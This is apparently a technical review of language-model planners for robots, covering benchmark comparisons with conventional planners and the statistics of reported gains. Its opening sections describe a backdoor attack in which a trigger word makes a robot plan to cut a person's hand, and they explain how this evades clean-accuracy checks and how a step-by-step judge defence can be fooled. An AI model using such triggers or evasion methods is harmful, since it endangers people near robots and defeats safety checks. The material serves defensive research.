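The attack targets the way developers adapt a general model to a particular robot. Developers can leave the model unchanged and train a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that the software adds to every request. The attacker must supply the training data for the soft prompt or have access to its training, and must then get a trigger word into a request once the robot is in use. The attacker does not need to change the main model or the robot's hardware.

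In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says that many robotics companies may use models trained by a third party. He adds that the attacker needs to know the model's architecture but does not need access to the model. The paper is less clear about this, because it lists the model's weights among the things the attacker can access during training. Al Nahian and colleagues tested only open models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

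They trained each of seven models with two triggers for the same harmful plan, which was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand. The attack's score, the average share of these three steps that appeared in the plan, was between 97.3% and 100% for every model and trigger. A plan that only found and picked up the knife would still score two thirds, so even the lowest average means that the cutting step appeared in at least about 92% of plans.

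Without a trigger, the backdoored models scored at least 99.4% on what the paper calls clean data accuracy. This measures only whether a plan avoids harmful steps, so a useless but harmless plan would score 100%. The plans' success rate in a household simulator is a better test of normal behaviour. For five models, the average success rate over six tasks was 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the backdoor than without it, so a buyer who checked only the average would see nothing wrong.

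Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. Llama 2's rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. These changes might help a buyer detect tampering if they had a clean version to compare, but they could also be ordinary differences between two rounds of training.

The researchers also showed a real robot arm following a triggered plan with a toy knife and a model hand. This confirms that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for the hardware. The paper suggests several defences but does not test them.

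### Judging a plan one step at a time

Separating trusted from untrusted text does not stop a backdoor, because the trigger can arrive in the request itself. A defence can instead examine the plan, whatever caused it. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, describe a system from the same research group that works like this:

1. Software removes objects that the plan does not involve from the scene description.
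2. A language model acting as a judge receives the next action, the current scene and the actions so far, and decides whether the action is malicious.
3. If it is, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, a second call to a language model updates the scene to show the action's effect, and the judge moves on to the next action.

Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives an example of why the updates matter. Throwing away a cardboard box is usually harmless, but not if the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

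To test the system, Altaweel and colleagues built HarmPlan, a dataset of harmless and harmful household plans (1,438 in total, according to the *PROTEA* project page). They wrote 91 harmful behaviours, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on, and inserted them into harmless plans. The harmful steps are all together at the start or end of the plan in the easy cases, and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones.

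The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full scene description at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
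| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three judges, PROTEA caused many more false alarms and caught almost no additional harmful plans. Because the judges saw one action at a time, they wrongly flagged robots for approaching a bin, switching on a second light or throwing away clean towels.

PROTEA did help three other models that had missed many harmful plans when they read each plan whole. Llama 3.3 70B had caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. All three did better when they judged plans step by step, including on hard plans. Some of the improvement came from removing irrelevant objects, which on its own raised their recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans. Altaweel and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the model that judges the plans.

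False alarms could make PROTEA impractical at home. If half of HarmPlan's plans were harmless, GPT-4o-mini's results would mean PROTEA stopped about 22% of harmless plans and the simpler method about 10%. At PROTEA's rate, a robot that ran ten harmless errands a day would stop needlessly about twice a day.

Every judge had its lowest recall on harmful plans in which the robot threw away something important, such as keys, a wallet or a phone, although PROTEA did much better on these than the other methods. Throwing things away is a normal chore, so the judge has to recognise the object's value to its owner.

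PROTEA makes two model calls per action, or 24 for a twelve-step plan. That may be acceptable for a language-model planner, whose skills each take several seconds, but not for checking a VLA's movements.

The harmful plans in HarmPlan did not come from attacks on a planner, so PROTEA's results don't show how well it would detect MuTRAP or planted text. MuTRAP's plan should be relatively easy to catch because cutting a hand is obviously harmful. An attack that makes a robot pick up a tomato instead of bread, as in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, would probably go undetected because that action is harmless.

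The defence also depends on a trustworthy judge and a correct scene description. If an attacker has changed the description so that the box of medicine appears to contain only packing paper, nothing in it would lead the judge to block the robot from throwing the box away.

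## Comparisons with conventional planners

A conventional planner normally starts from a file that lists the objects, the possible actions and the goal, whereas a language-model planner may start from a photograph of a kitchen and the sentence "bring me the mug". If the conventional planner succeeds more often, this may be partly because the person who wrote the file has already identified the mug and decided what the sentence means. A language model may have the higher success rate because nobody could write a complete file for the task.

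Researchers can compare planning alone by giving both systems the same file and time limit and checking every plan in the same way. They can compare whole robots by giving both systems the same images, instruction and skills. This second comparison should also account for preparation, since someone has to write a conventional planner's rules or collect a VLA's training demonstrations.

Tests on whole robots measure perception and navigation as well as planning. In Sim and colleagues' Toyota trials, one errand failed despite a valid plan because the robot did not identify a person within 30 seconds, although the person was in view throughout. In another, the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted, so it started the next step from the wrong spot. A conventional planner using the same perception and navigation software would probably have failed in the same way.

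### Planning from the same files

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a well-established conventional planner. All ten planners received the same PDDL files for 93 problems in five domains (families of problems that share a set of actions). Fast Downward had up to ten minutes per problem and solved 91 of them. The two best language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking and GPT-o1, each solved 59 (63.4%).

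| Domain | Average actions in Fast Downward's plans | Fast Downward | Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | GPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a lift | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 27 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Directing satellites | 40 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Tidying a room | 40 | 89.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Tending a bar | 99 | 100% | 7.1% | 28.6% |

Plan length explains only part of the gap. Satellite and tidying plans are about equally long, but the language models did far worse at tidying, where a robot with limited reach has to work around objects that block one another. Tidying is the domain most like a cluttered room, and the only one in which Fast Downward failed on any problems.

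These models date from June 2024 to February 2025, and later ones plan much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of objects. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

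The last column of the table shows Gemini's results after the researchers replaced every name in the files with a random string.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
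| Pushing boxes around a grid | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's overall lead comes from the sandwich and spanner domains, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. On the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156, so the overall ranking depends on the mix of domains. Gemini did worst at pushing boxes, which is probably the closest of the eight domains to clearing a crowded shelf because a badly placed box can block the way.

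Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory, but typically finished within seconds on a single processor core. The language models needed far more computing power. They can also return invalid plans, so the researchers checked every plan with a program. A robot that used Gemini to plan in this way would need the same check.

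Random names make no difference to a conventional planner, which uses names only to tell things apart. With random names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a larger effect on block-stacking problems. As they renamed more of the terms that describe the scene, such as "on" and "clear", the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, although the shortest solutions stayed the same. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions. A language-model planner may therefore do worse when its scene description contains codes such as "obj_17" instead of ordinary words.

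### Language models inside a task and motion planner

PDDL files leave out geometry, so these results are weak evidence of whether a language model can plan around an obstacle on a table. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested this with PDDLStream, which adds geometry. The study ran 13,750 evaluations, with 50 trials per setting and a 300-second limit per trial.

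Each of the 16 language-model variants combined one of two conventional TAMP algorithms with one of the four roles below, and the language model either answered directly or reasoned at length first. The conventional algorithm checked every suggestion and gave the model feedback on any failures.

| What the language model supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| The sequence of actions | Gemini models did well at most packing tasks, but most variants struggled when a box blocked the target |
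| Positions for objects or for the robot's base | Often good, even when five boxes had to fit in a small area |
| Both, in separate requests | No better than the weaker of the two roles above |
| Both, in a single request | Poor in nearly every setting |

No variant beat the conventional algorithms by more than chance in any setting, and the conventional algorithms were much faster. The language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, are all small and fast. Larger ones might plan better, but they might also use more of the 300 seconds.

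Every variant did poorly on the Rovers domain, in which two rovers collect a rock and a soil sample, photograph several targets and send the results to a lander. An obstacle divides the area, so only one of the rovers can reach any given sample or target. This constraint is not in the PDDL description, so a planner has to infer it from the geometry. The plans are also long, and many proposed plans missed part of the goal, such as returning the rovers to their starting positions. When asked for positions, the models often gave up and answered that none existed.

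Geometry can't fully explain the failures, because variants that received the full geometry also failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on the competition's version of Rovers, which has no geometry. Long plans that divide work between several robots seem to be hard for language models even without geometry. One of the two conventional algorithms was so ineffective on Rovers that Mendez-Mendez left it out of those tests.

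Adding geometric detail to the request caused logical mistakes in the plans. Packing only requires repeating the sequence of move, pick, move and place, and the models made few errors when they were given only the PDDL description. When they were also given object sizes and positions and had to generate positions themselves, the versions that answered directly often tried to pick up a box before moving to it, or applied an action to the wrong object. Mendez-Mendez concludes that the geometry made the models attend less to the PDDL rules. The combined request also asked for a low-cost plan, so the added work may have contributed.

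In the task with a blocked target, the PDDL rules leave out geometry, so they don't include the requirement that the red box be moved before the robot can grasp the blue box behind it. A model given only those rules has to learn this from a failed attempt.

In 129 of 132 comparisons, direct answers did at least as well as long reasoning, allowing for chance. Direct answers contained more errors but arrived sooner, and the conventional algorithm could reject a bad suggestion and get another. Several quick attempts were therefore usually more useful than one slow attempt, which could also be wrong.

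This advantage depends on having a reliable checker. In Goebel and Zips's test, where each model's first answer was final, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 63.4% of problems with extended reasoning and 58.1% without it. A robot that acts on a plan without checking it has more to gain from careful reasoning.

The study shows that these models are poor replacements for parts of a working planner. A language model can still help a planner, as LENS did by pruning the scene before planning.

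### Where the conventional side lost

Conventional planning does worse when nobody can describe the task fully in advance. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid planner, which uses GPT-4o as its language model, with its separate parts on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot attempted ten tasks with each method, apparently once each.

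| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 10/10 |
| Language model with its actions checked | 7/10 |
| Language model alone | 5/10 |
| Conventional planner alone | 3/10 |

In the hardest task, the robot had to put a blue bag next to a traffic cone. It was told only that a person nearby knew something about the bag. That person would hand the bag over only in exchange for a drink. The conventional planner failed because it cannot plan for an exchange that nobody has written into its rules. The language model completed the task both alone and in the hybrid.

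The conventional planner also failed at some simple requests, such as "Move to all objects one by one". A basic PDDL goal describes the final state, and here the final scene may look the same as the initial one. A request to pick up two objects and set them down again has the same problem. These failures may therefore reflect how the system expressed the goal more than how well it searched for a plan.

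Byrd and colleagues attribute the language model's failures to invented or impossible actions, but do not give a cause for each run. The explanation fits their simulated tests, where 23% to 30% of the actions GPT-4o proposed were invalid when proposed. The exact percentages from the real runs mean little, with only ten runs per method, but the hybrid completed every task that either part could complete alone.

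In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) had a UFactory 850 robot arm pour water, coffee beans and other materials between containers. Claude Sonnet 4 identifies which container to pour from and which to pour into. A fixed template then sets the order of picking, moving, pouring and placing, and a motion planner searches for collision-free movements. They compared this system with a hand-written script and with a version in which the language model chose the order of steps.

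| Task | Full system | Hand-written script | Language model chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, uncluttered scene | 8/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| Several sources | 7/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Several materials | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Complex, cluttered scene | 6/10 | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Total | 29/40 | 20/40 | 19/40 |

According to Hong and colleagues, the script failed on the harder tasks because its fixed sequence could not adapt to distractors, tight spaces or a change in which object an instruction referred to. The other version chose wrong objects and put steps in the wrong order, which left the robot in situations where the next step was impossible.

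The script represents conventional planning poorly because it never searches for a plan. A task and motion planning (TAMP) system with the same view of the scene could have chosen a different order or moved an obstacle. The full system also relies on conventional software for everything except interpreting the request, so its lead over the script is mainly evidence for combining language models with such software.

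Recovery from errors mattered even more than the order of steps. The full system succeeded in only 10 of 40 trials without retries, and in 16 without a safe pose to return to between steps. Hong and colleagues mention both features for the language-model baseline but not for the script, so the script may have failed some trials because it lacked them. However, it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on the easiest task, which suggests that it either could recover from errors or rarely needed to.

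### TiPToP against VLAs

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar et al., 2026) compares whole robot systems more fairly, giving both a TAMP system and a VLA only camera images and a one-sentence instruction. The TAMP system, TiPToP, takes a pair of images from a wrist camera. Off-the-shelf models estimate depth and propose grasps, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 identifies the objects and turns the instruction into a goal, such as having the crackers on the tray. A TAMP algorithm then searches for a complete plan, which may include moving an object that blocks a grasp. The robot carries out the plan without taking new images.

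The VLA was π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations from the same type of robot. TiPToP used no robot training data. Each system ran five or ten trials in each of 28 tabletop scenes.

| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, one object to move | 22/40 | 27/40 |
| With distractors | 27/45 | 12/45 |
| Instruction needs interpretation | 26/40 | 10/40 |
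| Several steps | 23/40 | 6/40 |
| Total | 98/165 | 55/165 |

TiPToP led the VLA by more in its developers' tests than in tests at another university, whose team also contributed to the paper. On the developers' own robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and the VLA in 9. On the other university's robot, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 trials and the VLA in 27. The two groups used different tasks, which might explain the smaller gap, but the second result is the better guide to how the system would do elsewhere.

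The two systems had different weaknesses. In simulation, TiPToP failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while the VLA succeeded nine times. TiPToP approximated each object with a shape without hollows, which fits a banana badly. It also completed only one of five trials with red cubes because it could not retry after a grasp slipped, while the VLA completed all five.

In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced the causes of all 55 of TiPToP's failures. Grasping caused 31, errors in the reconstructed shapes caused 13, and mistakes by the vision-language model caused 6. The planning algorithm failed to find a plan in time in only 5. Preventing most of these failures would therefore require better grasping or a second look at the scene rather than a better search.

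The simple scenes and the distractor scenes in the table involve different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of clutter on each system's success. Three scenes come closer to a direct test, since all of them involve putting crackers on a tray, with more distraction each time. TiPToP succeeded in all five trials of each, while the VLA succeeded in three, three and none. TiPToP had more trouble with obstacles than with distractors. It packed coffee pods onto a tray in four of five trials without an obstacle, but in only one of five with one.

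TiPToP also did well on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of household tasks with 1,000 episodes per task. Its average success rate on nine pick-and-place tasks was 46.1%, against 41.3% for the best VLA that had not trained on the benchmark's own simulators and 13.6% for π0.5-DROID. A VLA that had trained on them averaged 60.1%. The nine tasks suit TiPToP because they don't involve opening or closing things, which it cannot yet do. An episode counted as a success if the goal held at any moment, even if the robot later undid it.

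Although TiPToP plans before it acts, it was faster than the VLA in the simplest cracker scene. Its successful trials took an average of 15 seconds, including 7 for perception and planning, while the VLA's took 32. The VLA often hovered over objects and repeated grasps.

### How hybrids divide the work

TiPToP uses a language model to interpret the request and a search algorithm to decide what to do. Byrd and colleagues' planner gives the language model more control, but only when the search fails:

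1. The language model turns the request into a PDDL goal.
2. A conventional planner looks for a complete plan, and the robot carries it out if there is one.
3. If there is no plan, or an action fails unexpectedly, the language model proposes the next action.
4. The conventional planner checks that action's preconditions. If they do not hold, it plans the steps that would make them hold.
5. The robot acts, and the process starts again with an updated scene.

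If the language model proposes putting a mug in the sink before the robot has picked it up, the conventional planner adds the missing pick-up step. On 134 simulated household tasks, this check alone raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.9% to 97.0%. Adding a search for a complete plan raised it only to 98.5%, although the search then supplied 77% of all actions.

On 16 less clearly defined tasks, such as "Cook an egg" for a robot with no cooking skill, the search supplied only 6% of actions. GPT-4o completed 5 tasks alone, 12 with the check and 15 with the full hybrid. The hybrid relied more on the language model as the tasks became harder to describe in PDDL.

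A language model can also choose the actions and leave all the geometry to other software. In *Lang2Manip* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a list of picks, places, moves and pushes, each with details such as the grasp direction. Separate programs then calculate the grasp, the joint angles and a collision-free path. If no joint angles would bring the gripper to the right place, the failure is reported to the language model, which can change the plan.

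The language model can also write the search program itself. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner*, found that GPT-4o's first program often just printed a plan the model had made up. They therefore used one copy of the model to write the program, another to write a test of the answer, and a third to request improvements for up to three rounds. Across seven kinds of planning task, average success rose from 13.9% with direct answers to 52.3%. For stacking blocks, it rose from 0.7% to 48.2%. The model had complete information about the scene, so these figures do not include errors in perception.

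In the most ambitious division of labour, the language model writes the conventional planner's rules as well as its goal. This could save experts a great deal of work, but the rules may be wrong. When Mendez-Mendez tried it with PDDLStream, some of the files the model wrote omitted the requirement to avoid collisions, and others described a starting scene in which the goal was already met. *TESS* (2026) adds that most methods of this kind still struggle with large numbers of objects, which is a serious limitation in clutter.

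Stronger language models may gain less from a conventional planner, at least on small problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests models with and without a PDDL pipeline on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. The pipeline raised GPT-5 mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%, but Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way, which left little room for improvement. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks are also small, with at most five blocks, compared with up to 477 in Corrêa and colleagues' test.

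Some hybrids give easy problems to the language model and hard ones to the conventional planner, so they have to estimate difficulty beforehand. Debnath and colleagues found that a decades-old calculation does this well. It estimates the effort needed to reach the goal as if no action ever undid anything, so a robot's hand would still count as empty after picking up a mug. Its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with a ranking by the length of the shortest plan, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.40 for a neural network they had designed for the purpose.

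A problem that is easy for a search algorithm may be hard for a language model. Random names made the tested model fail more often without changing the length of the shortest plan. A hybrid planner therefore also needs a record of how often its language model succeeds on similar problems.

Checking a plan before acting also has limits, because the check uses the robot's own reconstruction of the scene. Hong and colleagues' system tests every movement for collisions before the arm moves. It failed once in ten trials of putting fruit in a bowl. It misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something during a movement that had passed the test. TiPToP has a similar weakness, since it plans from a single viewpoint and needs at least part of every relevant object to be visible. A hybrid for cluttered rooms would also have to search for hidden objects,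 as SSF does.

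## How to read a reported relative gain

TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials, and the VLA it was compared with succeeded in 55. A researcher could truthfully describe this as a lead of 26 percentage points, a relative gain of 78%, or 39% fewer failures. These figures sound very different, and none of them shows whether the comparison was fair or how much of the lead could be due to chance.

### Five measures of one result

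Let c be a robot's success rate in clean conditions, b its rate in a harder condition, and m its rate in that harder condition with a new method. In the simulated LENS test, where extra bowls made it harder for π0.5 to pick the right one, c was 85%, b was 50% and m was 69%.

| Measure | Formula | LENS |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | m − b | 19 points |
| Relative gain | (m − b) / b | 38% |
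| Cut in failures | (m − b) / (1 − b) | 38% |
| Share of clean performance kept | b / c without the method, m / c with it | 59% without LENS, 81% with it |
| Share of lost performance recovered | (m − b) / (c − b) | 54% |

The relative gain and the cut in failures match here only because the baseline is 50%. A rise from 5% to 10% is a relative gain of 100% but removes 5% of the failures. A rise from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of 6% but removes half of them. Both are gains of 5 percentage points, so an author can make either one look large by choosing the measure.

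A relative gain does not reverse a relative loss of the same size, because the gain is measured from the lower rate. The extra bowls cut π0.5's success rate from 85% to 50%, a relative loss of 41%. A relative gain of 41% would raise it only to 71%, and returning to 85% would take a relative gain of 70%.

The share of lost performance recovered measures robustness most directly. By this measure, LENS recovered slightly more than half of the performance lost to the bowls. The measure becomes meaningless when the loss is small. If clutter lowered a robot's success rate from 85% to 83% and a new method restored it to 85%, the method would have recovered 100% of a loss that could easily be noise.

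### Baselines at or near zero

Liao and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm, which tried to pick up each of four toy fruits ten times with LENS and ten times without.

| Fruit | With LENS | Without LENS | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 5/10 | 2/10 | 30 points | 150% |
| Pear | 3/10 | 0/10 | 30 points | Undefined |
| Banana | 3/10 | 0/10 | 30 points | Undefined |
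| Apple | 7/10 | 0/10 | 70 points | Undefined |
| Total | 18/40 | 2/40 | 40 points | 800% |

Relative gain divides by the baseline rate, so it is undefined when the baseline is zero. A robot that fails ten times in a row may still succeed occasionally, so calling the gain infinite would also be wrong. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% confidence intervals for every possible result of ten trials, and the interval for 0/10 runs from 0% to 28%.

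Pooling the results across fruits gives a relative gain, but a single baseline success more or less would change it greatly. The gain would be 1,700% with one baseline success instead of two, and 500% with three. The difference in success rate would change by only 2.5 percentage points either way.

The rows with undefined gains also differ in how strongly they support LENS. If LENS made no difference and the pear's three successes fell at random among the 20 trials, all three would land in the LENS trials about 11% of the time. All seven of the apple's successes would do so about once in 650 times.

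### Rankings that reverse

In RoboQuest, general models directly controlling a robot did worse when an object they needed started out of view. Which model's performance dropped more depends on how the drop is measured.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all objects in view | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Success, an object out of view | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| Success lost | 12.5 points, or 43% | 8.5 points, or 52% |
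| Progress, all objects in view | 57.6% | 45.8% |
| Progress, an object out of view | 53.5% | 38.6% |
| Progress lost | 4.1 points, or 7% | 7.2 points, or 16% |

Astra's success rate fell by more points, partly because it started higher, while Opus's fell by a larger proportion. Progress gives partial credit for how much of the task the robot had completed by the end, and Opus's progress fell more in both points and proportion. The second row is probably the most useful for choosing between the two. With an object out of view, Astra succeeded twice as often as Opus, and as often as Opus did with everything in view.

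These rankings are also uncertain because each model had about 67 episodes at each level of visibility. A rough 95% interval for Astra's 12.5-point loss extends 14 points either way, so it includes zero.

The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. Over all ten RoboQuest tasks, Astra led Opus by 9.4 points, a relative gain of 68%. Without the puzzle box, by far the easiest task, the lead shrank to 7.3 points but the relative gain rose to 94%. Liu and colleagues publish both sets of success rates. A paper that dropped the easy task and reported only the relative gain would make Astra's lead look larger.

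### Success and collision-free success

A loss can double under a stricter definition of success. The figures below come from RoboPRO, where clutter included obstacles in the robot's path.

| VLA | Success lost to clutter | Collision-free success lost to clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9 points, or 13% | 18 points, or 27% |
| π0 | 13 points, or 22% | 23 points, or 41% |
| X-VLA | 10 points, or 20% | 19 points, or 40% |

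The gap was even wider in the larger kitchen, where X-VLA's success rate fell by a relative 13% and its collision-free success rate by a relative 51%. In that kitchen's cluttered scenes, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in 65% of trials, but π0.5 succeeded without a collision in 39% and X-VLA in 33%. A claim that a robot "keeps 87% of its performance in clutter" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether trials with collisions count as successes.

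Averages of relative losses can also mislead. Clutter reduced X-VLA's success rate by a relative 18%, 17%, 50% and 13% in RoboPRO's four rooms, an average of 25%. But its average success rate fell from 50% to 40%, a relative loss of 20%. The small kitchen heavily influences the first figure because X-VLA succeeded in only 22% of clean trials there, so losing 11 points halved its score. Averaging the success rates before calculating the loss avoids this.

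Chance is a minor concern for the overall RoboPRO figures, since Li and colleagues ran 1,600 trials per model in each condition. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for π0.5's 9-point loss is about 3 points either way. Tests on real robots usually have far fewer trials.

### Intervals and paired tests

SSF found and retrieved its target in 14 of 16 real-robot trials, compared with 7 of 16 for a language-model planner. That is a lead of 44 percentage points, a relative gain of 100%, and 78% fewer failures.

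A 95% Wilson interval shows how precisely a number of trials pins down a success rate. With an observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For SSF, p is 0.875 and n is 16, so the interval is (0.995 ± 0.202) / 1.240, or 64% to 97%. The planner's interval is 23% to 67%.

The intervals overlap slightly, but this doesn't mean that there is no real difference. For the true rates to be equal, SSF's rate would have to be near the bottom of its interval and the planner's near the top, which is much less likely than either alone. Separate intervals also don't account for both methods having attempted the same 16 search problems.

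| | Planner succeeded | Planner failed |
|---|---|---|
| SSF succeeded | 7 | 7 |
| SSF failed | 0 | 2 |

McNemar's test uses only the trials in which one method succeeded and the other failed. If the two methods were equally good, each of these trials would be like a coin toss. When the first method alone succeeds in d trials and the second alone in e, the exact version given in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) is:

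p-value = 2 Σ C(d + e, i) (1/2)^(d + e), for i from 0 to the smaller of d and e

C(d + e, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials from d + e. The formula applies when d and e differ. Here d is 7 and e is 0, so the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. A split this uneven would arise by chance 1.6% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold conventionally used for statistical significance.

Agarwal and colleagues report the same p-value, along with one of 0.031 for the comparison with the geometry-only search, which SSF beat in six trials and never lost to. A standard test that ignored the pairing would give 0.054 for that second comparison, so only the paired test puts the result below the usual 0.05 threshold.

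The evidence is still fragile, because the p-value would have been 0.125 if the planner had won one of the seven trials instead. The 16 problems are also not fully independent, since they involved only eight objects, each with two starting positions for the robot. The test supports the claim that SSF was better in this office, but not that it is twice as good.

A relative gain can have its own interval. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of research on robot hands, recommends calculating it from the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. With n trials for each rate:

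ln(m/b) ± 1.96√((1 − m)/nm + (1 − b)/nb)

The 38% relative gain in the simulated LENS result is an imprecise estimate, because there were only 100 trials per condition. Calculated on a log scale and converted back, the range is 9% to 75%, assuming the two sets of trials are independent.

### Many comparisons and the best-looking task

A 5% risk of a false positive applies to one test. If a paper makes 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

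The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. SSF's two comparisons both have adjusted p-values of 0.031, so they remain significant. *VLA Foundry* (2026), which describes software for training and testing VLAs, similarly limits the risk of any false positive to 5% across a whole set of model comparisons.

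Reporting only the most impressive task is harder to correct for because readers may not know how many others were tested. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time with or without a new method, and researchers run ten trials with it and ten without it on each of ten tasks. There is a 45% chance that at least one task will show a gain of 40 percentage points or more. Hard tasks are especially tempting to highlight because their low baselines make relative gains look large.

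When the target was in a closed container, SSF succeeded in 4 of 4 trials and the planner in 1 of 4, a relative gain of 300%. The methods differed in only three trials, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. Even if the planner had failed all four trials, the p-value would be 0.125. It can't fall below 0.05 unless the methods differ in at least six trials, and with exactly six, all must favor the same method. Agarwal and colleagues apply the test only to the totals, which is the right choice with so few trials.

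Large simulated tests can also fail to show that a gain is real. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports a 3.2-point lead over 500 paired episodes on LIBERO's Long tasks, but the 95% interval, from −1.2 to 7.8 points, includes zero. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an audit of LIBERO results found that many published improvements were not statistically significant.

Repeating the same scene adds less evidence than testing a new one. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) runs each scene three times and relies mainly on intervals that group the runs by scene, because McNemar's test would treat the runs as independent and make the results look too certain. The paper doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, and it acknowledges that several borderline findings would lose significance if it did.

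### What the baseline had to work with

A relative gain depends as much on the system used for comparison as on the method being tested. In the simulated test by Koh and colleagues, a system that could decline to grasp succeeded in 19 of 25 trials. Its success rate was 58% higher than that of the strongest competing system (12 of 25), 204% higher than that of the weakest (6 of 24), and 10% lower than that of the best simplified version of the same system (21 of 25).

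Researchers often have to rebuild the systems they compare their robot against, and the rebuilt versions may perform worse than the originals. Koh and colleagues state that their four comparison systems don't reproduce the complete originals. They also don't claim a statistically significant lead, because they had used the same scenes during development and two of the comparison systems were each missing a trial.

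Modifying a baseline can raise or lower its performance. Agarwal and colleagues gave their language-model baseline an extra routine for exploring unseen space, which it needed when the robot started facing away from the target. They also replaced the planner in the geometry-only baseline with one that chooses the best immediate action. SSF chooses actions the same way, so the comparison isolates SSF's use of common sense, but it doesn't show how the original geometry-only system would have performed.

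The new method may also have information that the baseline lacks. In simulation, LENS used exact object outlines to paint out the extra bowls, while π0.5 on its own received the ordinary image. Some of the 19-point gain might come from those outlines rather than from the language model's choice of objects. A good additional baseline would use the same outlines but a simple rule for choosing which objects to remove. Liao and colleagues tried simple rules with the contact-based controller, keeping either the three nearest objects or those within a fixed distance, and LENS succeeded more often. They report no such comparison for the VLA.

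Extra attempts can produce a large gain with no improvement in the method. A robot that succeeds 40% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. In the LENS tests of task and motion planning (TAMP), the researchers allowed two more rounds of pruning after a failure, so they also reran the ordinary planner twice.

The two systems should also face the same scenes. The contact-based controller had 15 more trials with LENS than without it, probably in the most crowded scenes, so the unequal totals may understate LENS's lead. Even if all 15 extra trials succeeded, LENS would still have succeeded in 24 of the 30 matching trials, compared with 17 for the controller alone.

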